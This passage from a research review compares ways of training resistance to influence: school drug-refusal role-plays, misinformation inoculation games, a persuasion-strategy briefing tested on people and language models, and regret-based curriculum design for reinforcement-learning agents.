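| Smoked in the past 30 days (share of pupils) | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The difference in drunkenness is large for a set of classroom lessons, and it seems to have lasted. A later analysis that Hansen and Dusenbury cite followed pupils through eleventh grade and found that those who had received norm lessons drank and smoked less throughout and increased their use more slowly. However, Hansen went on to build a commercial-style prevention programme, All Stars, around these lessons. Specialists employed by the university also taught the lessons under close control, so ordinary teachers might get less out of them.

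Refusal training failed even though pupils learned to refuse. In *Testing the Generalizability of Intervening Mechanism Theories*, Donaldson, Graham and Hansen (1994) followed 3,077 pupils who were in fifth grade (aged about 10 or 11). Refusal lessons improved refusal skills, but better skills did not predict less drinking, smoking or marijuana use later. Norm lessons changed what pupils believed about their peers, and those beliefs did predict less use. The pattern was almost identical for boys and girls, across ethnic groups, in public and private schools, and for pupils at high and low risk.

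Pupils who had received norm lessons also reported fewer offers of drugs, possibly because whole classes took the lessons together, including pupils who might otherwise have made the offers. If so, the lessons worked partly by making those pupils less likely to offer drugs, which individual refusal practice cannot do.

Scheier, Botvin and colleagues (1999), in *Social Skills, Competence, and Drug Refusal Efficacy*, object that four of the nine refusal-training lessons in this trial covered the consequences of substance use, and that knowing these could strengthen a pupil's motive to refuse. That should have helped the refusal programme, which makes its failure more striking. However, five lessons at most is not much practice, and a longer course might have done better.

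A second project, the Alcohol Misuse Prevention Study in Michigan, began with lessons on saying no and later added more role-play and material on norms. Two analyses of its data disagree about why the programme worked where it did. *The mediating influence of refusal skills in preventing adolescent alcohol misuse* (1997) reports that better refusal skills accounted for part of the effect. *Preventing alcohol misuse* (2000) reports that norms accounted for part of it but refusal skills did not. The earlier analysis seems to have examined skills without also considering norms, and when a programme changes both at once, such an analysis can easily credit skills with an effect of norms. For that reason, and because it agrees with the California result, the later finding deserves more weight.

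### What happened in the role-play

Scheier and colleagues describe the usual lesson. Pupils learn to recognize an offer, practise refusing it in role-play, and build up a stock of replies to use outside the classroom. In the role-play, one partner makes the offer and the other has to refuse it.

The researchers in California tested their pupils in much the same way. *Evaluation of Resistance Skills Training Using Multitrait-Multimethod Role Play Skill Assessments* describes a role-play in which somebody offered the pupil a beer and three people rated the reply: an adult data collector, a student observer, and the pupil. Pupils who had taken the refusal lessons performed better than those who had taken another programme.

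Trained pupils could refuse a drink in a role-play, but they knew they were performing for an adult and which answer the adult wanted. A pupil who intends to drink that weekend can refuse an imaginary beer as well as anyone. The role-play measured whether pupils were able to refuse, but drinking depends at least as much on whether they want to refuse.

Adolescents also influence each other in ways that the exercise leaves out. *A Moderated Mediation Model to Predict Adolescent Resistance to Peer Influence* lists imitation and perceived norms alongside direct encouragement. A boy may start drinking because everybody at the party has a bottle, without ever getting an offer he could refuse. Pupils practiced against only one kind of opponent, the kind who asks outright, and may have overfitted to it.

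The partner was also wrong every time, and that one-sided mix favours blanket refusal. The trials counted drinks, cigarettes and drug use, so it is hard to know whether the lessons had that effect. A pupil could have become more suspicious of friends in general, including those who invited her to join a team or told her to see a doctor, and still have looked like a success.

Some evidence does support teaching refusal. Scheier and colleagues followed a group of pupils from eighth to tenth grade. None had received prevention lessons, and those who rated their own refusal skills as poor went on to drink more. The researchers concluded that programmes should teach refusal. But a pupil who says she would find it hard to turn down a drink may partly mean that she would like one. That would explain why poor self-rated skill predicts more drinking even though training the skill doesn't reduce it.

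### Can rehearsal make drinking look normal?

Students who spend several weeks rehearsing answers to offers of beer may reasonably conclude that such offers are common and that many people their age accept them. Beliefs about peers predicted drinking in the California trial, so lessons that raised students' estimates of peer drinking could do harm even while improving their ability to refuse. Any trainer carries this risk, because learners can take its choice of challenges as evidence of what the world is like.

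Designers of prevention programmes have reason to take the possibility of harm seriously. *The Best of Practices, the Worst of Practices* (2003) reports that so many early drug-education programmes had negative effects that a 1973 government report recommended a moratorium on them. Those programmes came before refusal training, but Donaldson, Graham and colleagues, who ran the California trial, raised the same question about their own lessons. Their paper *Resistance-Skills Training and Onset of Alcohol Use* (1995) presents evidence for both beneficial and "potentially harmful" effects in public and Catholic schools.

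The main results of that trial give little sign of harm. The share of pupils who had ever been drunk rose by 11 percentage points both in classes that received only refusal training and in classes that received only information. If rehearsing refusals had made drinking look normal enough to matter, the first group should have done worse. *Are school based resistance skills training programs effective*, a review of 16 studies that measured actual drinking, also concludes that most of the programmes did little or nothing but were not harmful.

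*School-based programmes to reduce and prevent substance use in different age groups* (Onrust, Otten and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 288 programmes with 436,180 pupils, reports more worrying figures. For each age group, it compares programmes that contained a given ingredient with those that did not. The results below are for refusal training and alcohol, among programmes for all pupils regardless of risk. Positive numbers mean that programmes with refusal training did worse, measured in standard deviations of drinking.

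| Grades (approximate age) | Programmes | With refusal training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 (11–13) | 56 | 37 | 0.07 |
| 8–9 (13–15) | 23 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 10–12 (15–18) | 6 | 2 | −0.41 |

In grades 6 and 7, the average programme reduced drinking by 0.10 standard deviations, so those with refusal training probably helped, but less than the others. In grades 8 and 9, the average effect was about zero, which implies that pupils in programmes with refusal training drank slightly more than their controls. Onrust and colleagues also found worse results for refusal training among high-risk children in elementary school, for both alcohol and drugs.

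These numbers are weak evidence of harm. Nobody assigned refusal training at random, and programmes that include it differ from others in many ways. Onrust and colleagues also tested nearly 200 combinations of ingredient, substance and age in programmes for all pupils, and treated p-values as high as 0.09 as significant, so chance alone would produce almost 20 findings. For grades 6 and 7, they report a p-value of 0.01 in their text and 0.08 in their table. In the programmes for all pupils, refusal training showed no such link with smoking or drug use at any age, which is odd if rehearsing offers generally makes the behaviour seem normal. In programmes for high-risk pupils, it was linked to worse results on drug use in every age group except grades 8 and 9, but not to worse results on smoking.

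Even if refusal practice does increase drinking, the reason may not be that it makes drinking seem common. In grades 8 and 9, programmes that had pupils publicly promise not to use substances also had worse results on alcohol, though that link disappeared after the researchers allowed for study quality. Onrust and colleagues note that pupils of this age are often closed to adults' views. They may dislike having to perform adults' opinions in front of their classmates. To tell these explanations apart, a trial would have to measure how common pupils think drinking is, before and after rehearsal, and then track their drinking. On current evidence, refusal practice taught alone is probably useless against drinking in early adolescence and might be slightly harmful.

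### The case for combining skills with norms

Defenders of refusal training rarely propose teaching it alone. They argue that pupils need norms as a reason to refuse and practice to learn how. A pupil who wants to say no but freezes when a friend insists would need both.

Project Northland, in 24 school districts in northeastern Minnesota, is a good example of such a combination. Pupils in seventh grade discussed recorded scenes, acted out role-plays and learned that most people their age did not drink. They elected their own peer leaders, and teachers did not require the leaders to be non-drinkers. Parents and local groups also took part. Hansen and Dusenbury report that at the end of eighth grade 23.6% of pupils in the programme districts had drunk alcohol in the past month, against 29.2% elsewhere. For the past week the figures were 10.5% and 14.8%.

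Those reductions are useful, but they don't show that the rehearsal worked. Changes in peer norms and role models best predicted the change in drinking, and the project didn't test a version without refusal practice. A Scottish Government review finds that programmes are more likely to work when they combine social and personal development, resistance skills and norms. It also reports that the effects are small and that it is hard to tell which elements produce them.

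Some schools in the California trial did teach both refusal skills and norms, and refusal training still showed no overall benefit. This is the best evidence against the defenders of refusal training, but the overall effect averages schools that taught norms with schools that did not. A small benefit of refusal practice in the schools that taught norms could therefore be cancelled by a small harm in the others. *Drug Abuse Prevention Programming* (Donaldson, Sussman and colleagues, 1996) concludes that changing norms seems essential and that its effects may not depend on refusal practice. The paper adds that schools often teach only some of a programme's lessons. A school that kept the role-plays but dropped the lessons on norms would keep the part with weaker evidence.

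Age and experience may matter more than either side acknowledges. In the first version of the Michigan programme, fifth graders did not benefit, even with a booster course. Sixth graders who had already tried alcohol increased their drinking less than similar pupils without the programme, while those who had never drunk showed no difference. In the later version, with 1,725 pupils in 35 schools, only pupils who had been drinking without adult supervision seemed to benefit. The researchers suggested that these pupils had more reason to find the material relevant. Onrust and colleagues found a large benefit in grades 10 to 12, which fits this idea because older pupils meet more real offers and are better at resisting them. However, that finding rests on two programmes with refusal training and four without.

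Some evidence also supports repeating the lessons in later years. In Project Northland, the difference in drinking between participating and other districts had disappeared by tenth grade, after the programme had paused. When it resumed in eleventh grade, drinking again rose more slowly in the participating districts.

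## Games that let people play the manipulator

In the school role-plays, the pupil always played the target. Psychologists have tried the reverse in online games about misinformation, where the trainee plays the manipulator and learns the tricks by using them. The games grew out of McGuire's inoculation theory. McGuire protected one belief at a time, whereas the games teach people to recognize techniques that many false claims share.

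### How the games work

*Bad News*, the best known of these games, takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a fake news creator who tries to win followers without losing credibility. The player chooses which false stories to share and earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). A player whose credibility falls to zero loses. People had played the game more than a million times by the end of 2022.

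*Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. It covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) also tested *Harmony Square*, in which the player is a secret operative who disrupts a peaceful community during an election campaign.

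The games don't deceive players, who know that the stories are false and that they are only practising. The dose of misinformation is weak because players encounter it only in a simulation. However, they handle little besides misinformation, and the basic games give them no practice at recognizing an accurate report that quotes an expert or uses emotional language. If the base-rate argument is right, players will therefore learn to reject more of everything, whether true or false.

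Nobody tries to fool *Bad News* players, either. They launch the attack themselves, whereas McGuire's active trainees wrote answers to one, so the game gives players more practice at recognizing a technique than at answering it.

### The first results

In most tests of *Bad News*, people rate the reliability of short news items from 1 to 7, play the game, and then rate items again. In the first large test, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recount, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden put a voluntary survey inside the game. More than 14,000 players rated the same five items before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones changed by no more than 0.04.

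That survey had no control group, so in *Good News about Bad News* (2020), Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden assigned just under 200 people to play either *Bad News* or Tetris. The *Bad News* players became better at spotting manipulation in 18 false headlines and more confident in their judgements. Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper does not report those ratings.

The researchers had written most of these false items themselves. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) used false claims that had gone viral on social media, and found that players also resisted these better when the claims relied on techniques from the game. The protection doesn't seem to last long by itself. In a 2021 study by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, players still gave false headlines lower ratings 13 weeks later, but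 they had taken several tests in between. In a second experiment without the extra tests, the effect was negligible after nine weeks.

Most of these findings are resistance scores, so a player who came away distrusting all news would have looked like a success.

### More doubt, similar discrimination

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers, using the ratings of both true and false items. They used a signal detection method suited to rating scales, which treats each point on the scale as a threshold and counts every rating at or above it as belief. Each threshold gives a hit rate $H$, the share of true items believed, and a false-alarm rate $F$, the share of false items believed. Plotting $H$ against $F$ across all thresholds produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

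The area under this curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not need the bell-curve assumption behind $d'$. For response bias they used

$$B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}$$

averaged over the points on the scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a lean towards calling things false.

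The table shows their results for the first survey and for the four experiments in which they could compare a game group with a control group. Where people took several later tests, the second figure is the average.

| Experiment | Group | People | AUC, before and after | $B''_D$, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | *Bad News* | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues | *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
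| | Tetris | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 13-week study | *Bad News* | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Tetris | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Nine-week study | *Bad News* | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| | Tetris | 56 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!* trial | *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Tetris | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Bias rose in every game group, and much less in the control groups. Discrimination barely changed. Its largest gain in a controlled experiment was in the *Go Viral!* trial, on a follow-up test with easier items, and the Tetris players improved on that test too. After pooling all the data, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games increased bias by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control activities did. The difference for discrimination was 0.08, which was not significant.

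This is compatible with the first survey, where belief in false items fell much more than belief in true ones, because a shift in bias can produce that pattern without any improvement in skill. Suppose a player has a $d'$ of 2 and believes 97.7% of true items and 50% of false ones. If she becomes more suspicious and raises her threshold for believing anything by half a standard deviation, she will believe 93.3% of true items and 30.9% of false ones. Her $d'$ is still 2, even though her belief in false items has fallen by about 19 percentage points and her belief in true ones by only 4.4.

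The choice of items matters as well. The first survey's true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players gave them the highest possible rating about 60% of the time. Someone who remembers months of news about Brexit is unlikely to start doubting it after a 15-minute game, so the survey could easily have missed a general increase in distrust. Basol and colleagues used more obscure true items, such as one about the Super Bowl's television ratings, and belief in both true and false items fell.

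Modirrousta-Galian and Higham make a good case that the games increased distrust, but a weaker one that the games do not improve discrimination. The pooled difference was 0.08, and the test statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which includes improvements worth having. Only about 800 people took part in the four experiments with both a game group and a control group. The large first survey did find a small improvement, and the explanation about obvious items is plausible but came after the result.

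### The reply from 33 experiments

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, some testing games and others testing short videos about manipulation. Both kinds of training improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, and neither made them more distrustful overall. The team includes van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*.

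Part of the disagreement is probably about statistical power. An effect too small to detect among 800 people can be clear among 37,000, and the earlier confidence interval does not rule one out. The models also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate score for each person and then compared averages. With two true items and three false ones, each person's AUC is based on only six comparisons, so it is very noisy. Simchon and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which reduces this noise by estimating individuals and experiments together and sharing information between them. This should make small effects easier to detect, although the results depend more on assumptions about how people and ratings vary.

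These differences could reconcile the findings on discrimination, but they do less to explain why the smaller analysis found a clear effect on bias and the larger one found none. The videos may cause less distrust than the games, and the test items may also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that *Bad News* increased bias on a set of ambiguous items but not on a set that was easier to judge as true or false. Experiments with more recognizable true items would therefore show less distrust, even if the training had the same effect on people.

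In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford notes that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. He praises their open data and preregistration, but worries that a flaw shared by the group's experiments would affect the combined result no matter how many experiments it included. For example, the false items could have clear but unrealistic signs of being false.

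That worry goes to the heart of the dispute. A manipulation technique $T$ is evidence of falsehood only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid T)}{P(\text{true}\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid \text{false})}{P(T\mid \text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

In several early experiments, researchers wrote three false items to illustrate each technique in the game and took the true items from real news. This makes the first ratio on the right large, so players can score well by spotting techniques. Outside these experiments, many false claims are plainly worded, and many true ones are frightening or quote an authority. The ratio could therefore be close to one, in which case spotting techniques would help little.

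Other evidence is mixed. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (2024) reports that a game improved players' discernment even for stories from publishers on their own political side, which they had been more inclined to believe. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, finds that inoculation and media-literacy lessons made people more skeptical overall without making them better at telling true from false. According to its supplement, however, only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one received inoculation without feedback. The analysis also turned rating scales into categories and dropped people who chose the midpoint, which loses information.

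*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a frequently cited meta-analysis, is not a good basis for settling conflicting findings. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 11 studies did not belong in the meta-analysis's estimate for false claims. Those studies carried more than a third of the estimate's weight, and eight of them had measured something else.

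The games probably improve discrimination slightly on the kinds of items researchers have used, and the early versions probably also increased distrust. Nobody has shown convincingly that the improvement carries over to ordinary news. A good test would be run by an independent group and include true stories that use manipulation techniques and false stories that don't.

### Feedback on true and false items

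If the distrust comes from practising only on misinformation, adding true items should reduce it. Leder and colleagues tested something close to this in six experiments. After playing, participants rated real and false posts and chose which manipulation technique, if any, each one used. They then learned whether each post was real and whether their rating was correct.

The first two experiments, with 191 and 321 participants, randomly assigned people to play *Bad News* with or without feedback. A week later, those who had received feedback were better at identifying both false and real items. In the first experiment, this later test used different items from the ones people had received feedback on, so they had not simply memorized the answers.

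The other four experiments took place inside *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, with about 4,400 players. Discernment again improved with feedback, mainly because players recognized real news better. These comparisons are weaker because the researchers collected data with and without feedback at different times instead of randomly assigning players. Creators of the games also helped run the experiments. Still, general distrust would not make players better at recognizing real news, so this result is a good reason to include labelled true items in any game of this kind.

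It could also help explain the conflict over bias, since a game with feedback is a different treatment from the original. The effect of feedback without a game is much less certain. The synthesis of 30 experiments found no significant benefit, but only 57 people had received feedback alone.

### A briefing on how persuasion works

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasion techniques without making them suspicious of true claims. They replaced the game with a short briefing. To write it, they had a language model, GPT-4o, list the persuasive tactics in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. Two researchers then sorted the tactics into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the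 claims. Conspiracy theories tended to occur with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

This is a much wider range of examples than the six techniques in *Bad News*. Fact-checkers had rated just 4.3% of the claims true, so the figures describe roughly how often misinformation uses each strategy. They do not establish how often true claims use it, which is the denominator in the formula above. A reader needs both rates, because accurate reports also use some of these strategies, such as quoting authorities.

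Guo and colleagues therefore added a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how somebody communicates a claim, not whether it is true. To separate the effects of the two parts, they compared five conditions:

| Condition | What the reader received |
|---|---|
| No briefing | Nothing |
| Accuracy prompt | A question asking whether the claim is accurate |
| Reminder alone | The statement that persuasion is not proof of falsehood |
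| Strategies alone | The 13 groups, how common each is and which occur together |
| Full briefing | The strategies and the reminder |

In July 2026 they randomly assigned 749 American adults to these conditions. People who received the strategies also practised identifying them in three claims, with feedback. Everyone then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

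The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). On a secondary measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80% (p just under 0.05). The effect on the gap depended on how familiar the topic was, which Guo and colleagues had planned to test. The gap grew by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), but by only 0.04 on familiar ones.

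Clues about style would plausibly help most when people lack facts, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected their answers. About 15% of people in the two conditions with strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. There was no later test, and all the false claims came from a language model. After the full briefing, participants' explanations named one of the strategies for only 4.1% of false claims, compared with 1.3% after no briefing.

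The evidence on distrust is stronger. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five conditions, including the one with the strategies alone, and the planned statistical test ruled out all but small changes. In an exploratory analysis, the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points.

### What happens without the reminder

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now much less capable than the best available. Each model answered as 50 simulated American adults. The claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so that data could not have shown whether they were true.

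For GPT-4o-mini, the strategies alone widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 points to 1.61, and the full briefing widened it to 2.06. The reminder alone widened it to 1.00, and the accuracy prompt left it unchanged. However, the reminder did not make GPT-4o-mini better at ranking true claims above false ones. AUC, which measures this ability, was about 0.82 for the strategies with or without the reminder, compared with 0.68 for no briefing.

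Gemini 2.5 Flash responded very differently. On claims for which it reported having no factual basis, the strategies alone cut the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44. The average for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while the average for false claims stayed at about 4.4. Adding the reminder to the strategies raised the gap to 1.96.

Gemini lost confidence only in the true claims, so its judgement got worse and it gained no protection against the false ones. If it had become equally suspicious of everything, both ratings would have fallen and the gap would have stayed near 0.88. AUC was also lower with the strategies alone than with no briefing. Teaching suspicion can therefore do more damage than a shift in response bias would. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and the model may have lost confidence in them because it treated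 their references to authorities as warning signs.

GPT-4o-mini and the human participants did not react this way, so the harm depends on the trainee. These results don't show that lessons on manipulation generally make people doubt the truth. But a designer may not know in advance how a trainee will react, and a reminder is easy to add. An earlier experiment that Guo and colleagues cite also supports using a reminder with people, because inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt.

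Besides the caveat that persuasion is not proof, the models' reminder gave them a rule for deciding. They were to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and reserve their scepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. A designer who copied only the caveat might get a smaller benefit.

Knowledge of persuasion also helps attackers. When Guo and colleagues gave the strategies to GPT-4o and asked it to write false claims, simulated readers rated the believability of those claims at 2.94 points, compared with 2.68 for claims written without them. Giving the simulated readers the full briefing lowered their ratings of all the generated claims by 0.60 points on average, which more than cancelled the increase. But this test contained only false claims, so readers who had learned to doubt everything could have done just as well.

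## Mazes that are hard but solvable: setting difficulty by regret

Inoculation researchers still have no good way to measure in advance how strong a weakened argument should be. Difficulty is easier to measure when the trainee is a program, because a designer can let it attempt a challenge many times and count how often it succeeds. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed PAIRED, a way for the trainer to find the right difficulty by itself, and tested it mainly on mazes.

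The trainee is an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid but sees only the squares near itself. The trainer is a second program that designs the maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the blocks one at a time. A maze contains no arguments, true or false, so we can learn about difficulty from this case, but little about honesty.

### Rewarding the trainer

A trainer rewarded for the trainee's failure learns to wall off the goal, which guarantees failure and teaches the trainee nothing. Placing the blocks at random avoids this, but random blocks rarely form corridors or dead ends, and the mazes don't get harder as the trainee improves.

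PAIRED adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The trainer's reward is the regret, the gap between the two agents' scores:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\text{second agent}) - U_\theta(\text{trainee})$$

Here $\theta$ is the maze and $U_\theta$ is an agent's score in it, which is higher when the agent reaches the goal faster. Strictly, regret compares the trainee with the best possible agent, but nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated maze, so the second agent's score is used instead. Four invented mazes illustrate the difference between the two rewards.

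| Maze | Second agent's score | Trainee's score | Trainer's reward for failure | Trainer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trainer rewarded for the trainee's failure does best by walling off the goal, but under regret that maze earns it nothing and the short detour works best. Because quick solutions score higher, regret tends to be highest on the easiest maze that the trainee fails and the second agent solves. Once the trainee masters the detour, the gap between the two agents' scores on that maze closes, and the trainer has to build something harder. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", an educational term for tasks just beyond what a learner can already do.

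In each round, both agents make several attempts at a maze. The gap between them is the second agent's best score minus the trainee's average score, a measure that reduces noise. Reinforcement learning then updates all three programs, rewarding the trainer and the second agent for widening the gap and the trainee for closing it.

The debating coach could use the same scheme by adding a second student and earning credit only for objections that one student handles better than the other. But some objections can't be answered because they are right. If the judge gives points for conceding to those, a student who concedes will outscore one who blusters, so the coach has a reason to raise sound objections as well as bad ones. If the judge rewards only resistance, regret will select for better excuses. Setting difficulty by regret therefore still requires someone to label the challenges correctly.

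### Results on new mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed and the agents had never seen. Most methods did well on simple layouts. On a map called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose trainer was rewarded for failure and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. On another map, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Each percentage is based on 50 trials, ten by each of five separately trained agents, so the exact figures are uncertain.

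They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary pushed its joints. They rewarded the adversary either for the robot's failure or for regret, and limited its strength for the first 300 rounds. Once they removed the limit, the adversary rewarded for failure drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training, while the one rewarded for regret kept the task feasible.

Regret-based training also has a theoretical guarantee. If it reaches an equilibrium, where neither the trainee nor the pair opposing it can gain by changing strategy, the trainee has the smallest possible worst-case regret. At that equilibrium, the trainee will also solve every solvable maze, provided that some strategy can solve them all and that success and failure are clearly separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also argues for using regret, because training for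 the best worst-case score can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal in new situations.

### Where PAIRED breaks down

The guarantee doesn't ensure that training reaches equilibrium, and in practice training often goes wrong first. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues describe two failures in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). In mazes, the trainer settled on a narrow range of designs, and in one set of experiments its mazes became emptier during training. In a car-racing game, it found simple tracks that the second agent could drive and the trainee could not. The gap between the two agents' performance stayed wide, so the trainer had no incentive to change. After five million steps the trainee still couldn't drive a simple round track, although the second agent had learned to do so from the same tracks with the same algorithm.

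This problem differs from an impossible challenge because the tracks were easy and another agent had mastered them. The trainee had fallen behind, and practicing on them did not help it catch up. Regret depends on what another agent can do, so it is only a rough guide to what this trainee can learn next.

Mediratta and colleagues repaired much of the damage by rewarding all three programs for varied behaviour and having the trainee imitate the second agent. The average success rate on 12 test mazes rose from 24% to 59%. Rewarding variety alone gave 45% and imitation alone gave 18%, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding variety.

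A simpler method, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), did slightly better, at 64%. It generates mazes at random, estimates the trainee's regret on each, and trains the trainee only on those with the highest estimates. In that paper, agents trained this way did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED agents did after three billion. Selecting from random challenges works when enough of them are useful. It would work badly for persuasive arguments, because random strings of words almost never form one.

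Those regret estimates turned out to be poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two common ones on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. The estimates followed how often the robot already succeeded more than how much it could still learn, so it spent much of its training on levels it had mastered. Let $p$ now stand for the trainee's chance of success on a level. Rutherford and colleagues instead ranked levels by

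$$p(1-p)$$

which they call learnability. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is zero for levels the trainee always or never solves and highest at $p = 0.5$.

This simple rule beat the established methods in four test environments. In single-robot navigation, the only version of regret that did as well was one calculated with prior knowledge of which levels were solvable. The results therefore count against the existing estimates of regret, but not against the idea of using regret. More recently, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability, while *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) look for better estimates of regret.

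Even exact regret can mislead a trainer. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The trainer could show or hide the answer, and the rewards were ten times larger when it was hidden. A trainee that cannot see the answer can only guess, but its regret stays high because the correct lever would have earned more. The trainer therefore hid the answer almost every time, and the trainee became so used to guessing that it performed more or less at random even when the answer was visible.

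This resembles a failure that designers of persuasion practice should worry about, because the trainee had stopped using good evidence. PAIRED can fail in the same way, since the second agent's best attempt at a guessing game is just its luckiest. Beukman and colleagues solved the problem by training on the highest-regret levels first, then on levels that the trainee could tell apart from them. However, they designed their experiments to produce the failure, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

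### Why an opponent that always or never wins teaches nothing

The case for middling difficulty is stronger in the group-scored reinforcement learning described earlier, which many developers use for language models. Suppose $k$ of a model's $G$ attempts at a task succeed, and each success earns 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is $k/G$, and the spread, or standard deviation, is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

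Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives each success a weight of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure a weight of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average change in the model's parameters that would make its successful attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ for the same thing for its failed attempts. Multiplying by the weights and averaging over the group gives the update:

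$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar{s}_-\right] = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The model moves towards what its successes shared and away from what its failures shared, and $\sigma$ scales the step. If the opponent always or never wins, there is nothing to compare and $\sigma$ is zero.

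In large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Some developers leave out the division by the spread, which makes the multiplier $\sigma^2$. That approaches $p(1-p)$, the same quantity that Rutherford and colleagues use to choose levels. In small groups, there is also the chance that all the outcomes agree, which is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

| Chance of success $p$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | All eight outcomes agree |
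|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 16.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 43.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 92.3% |

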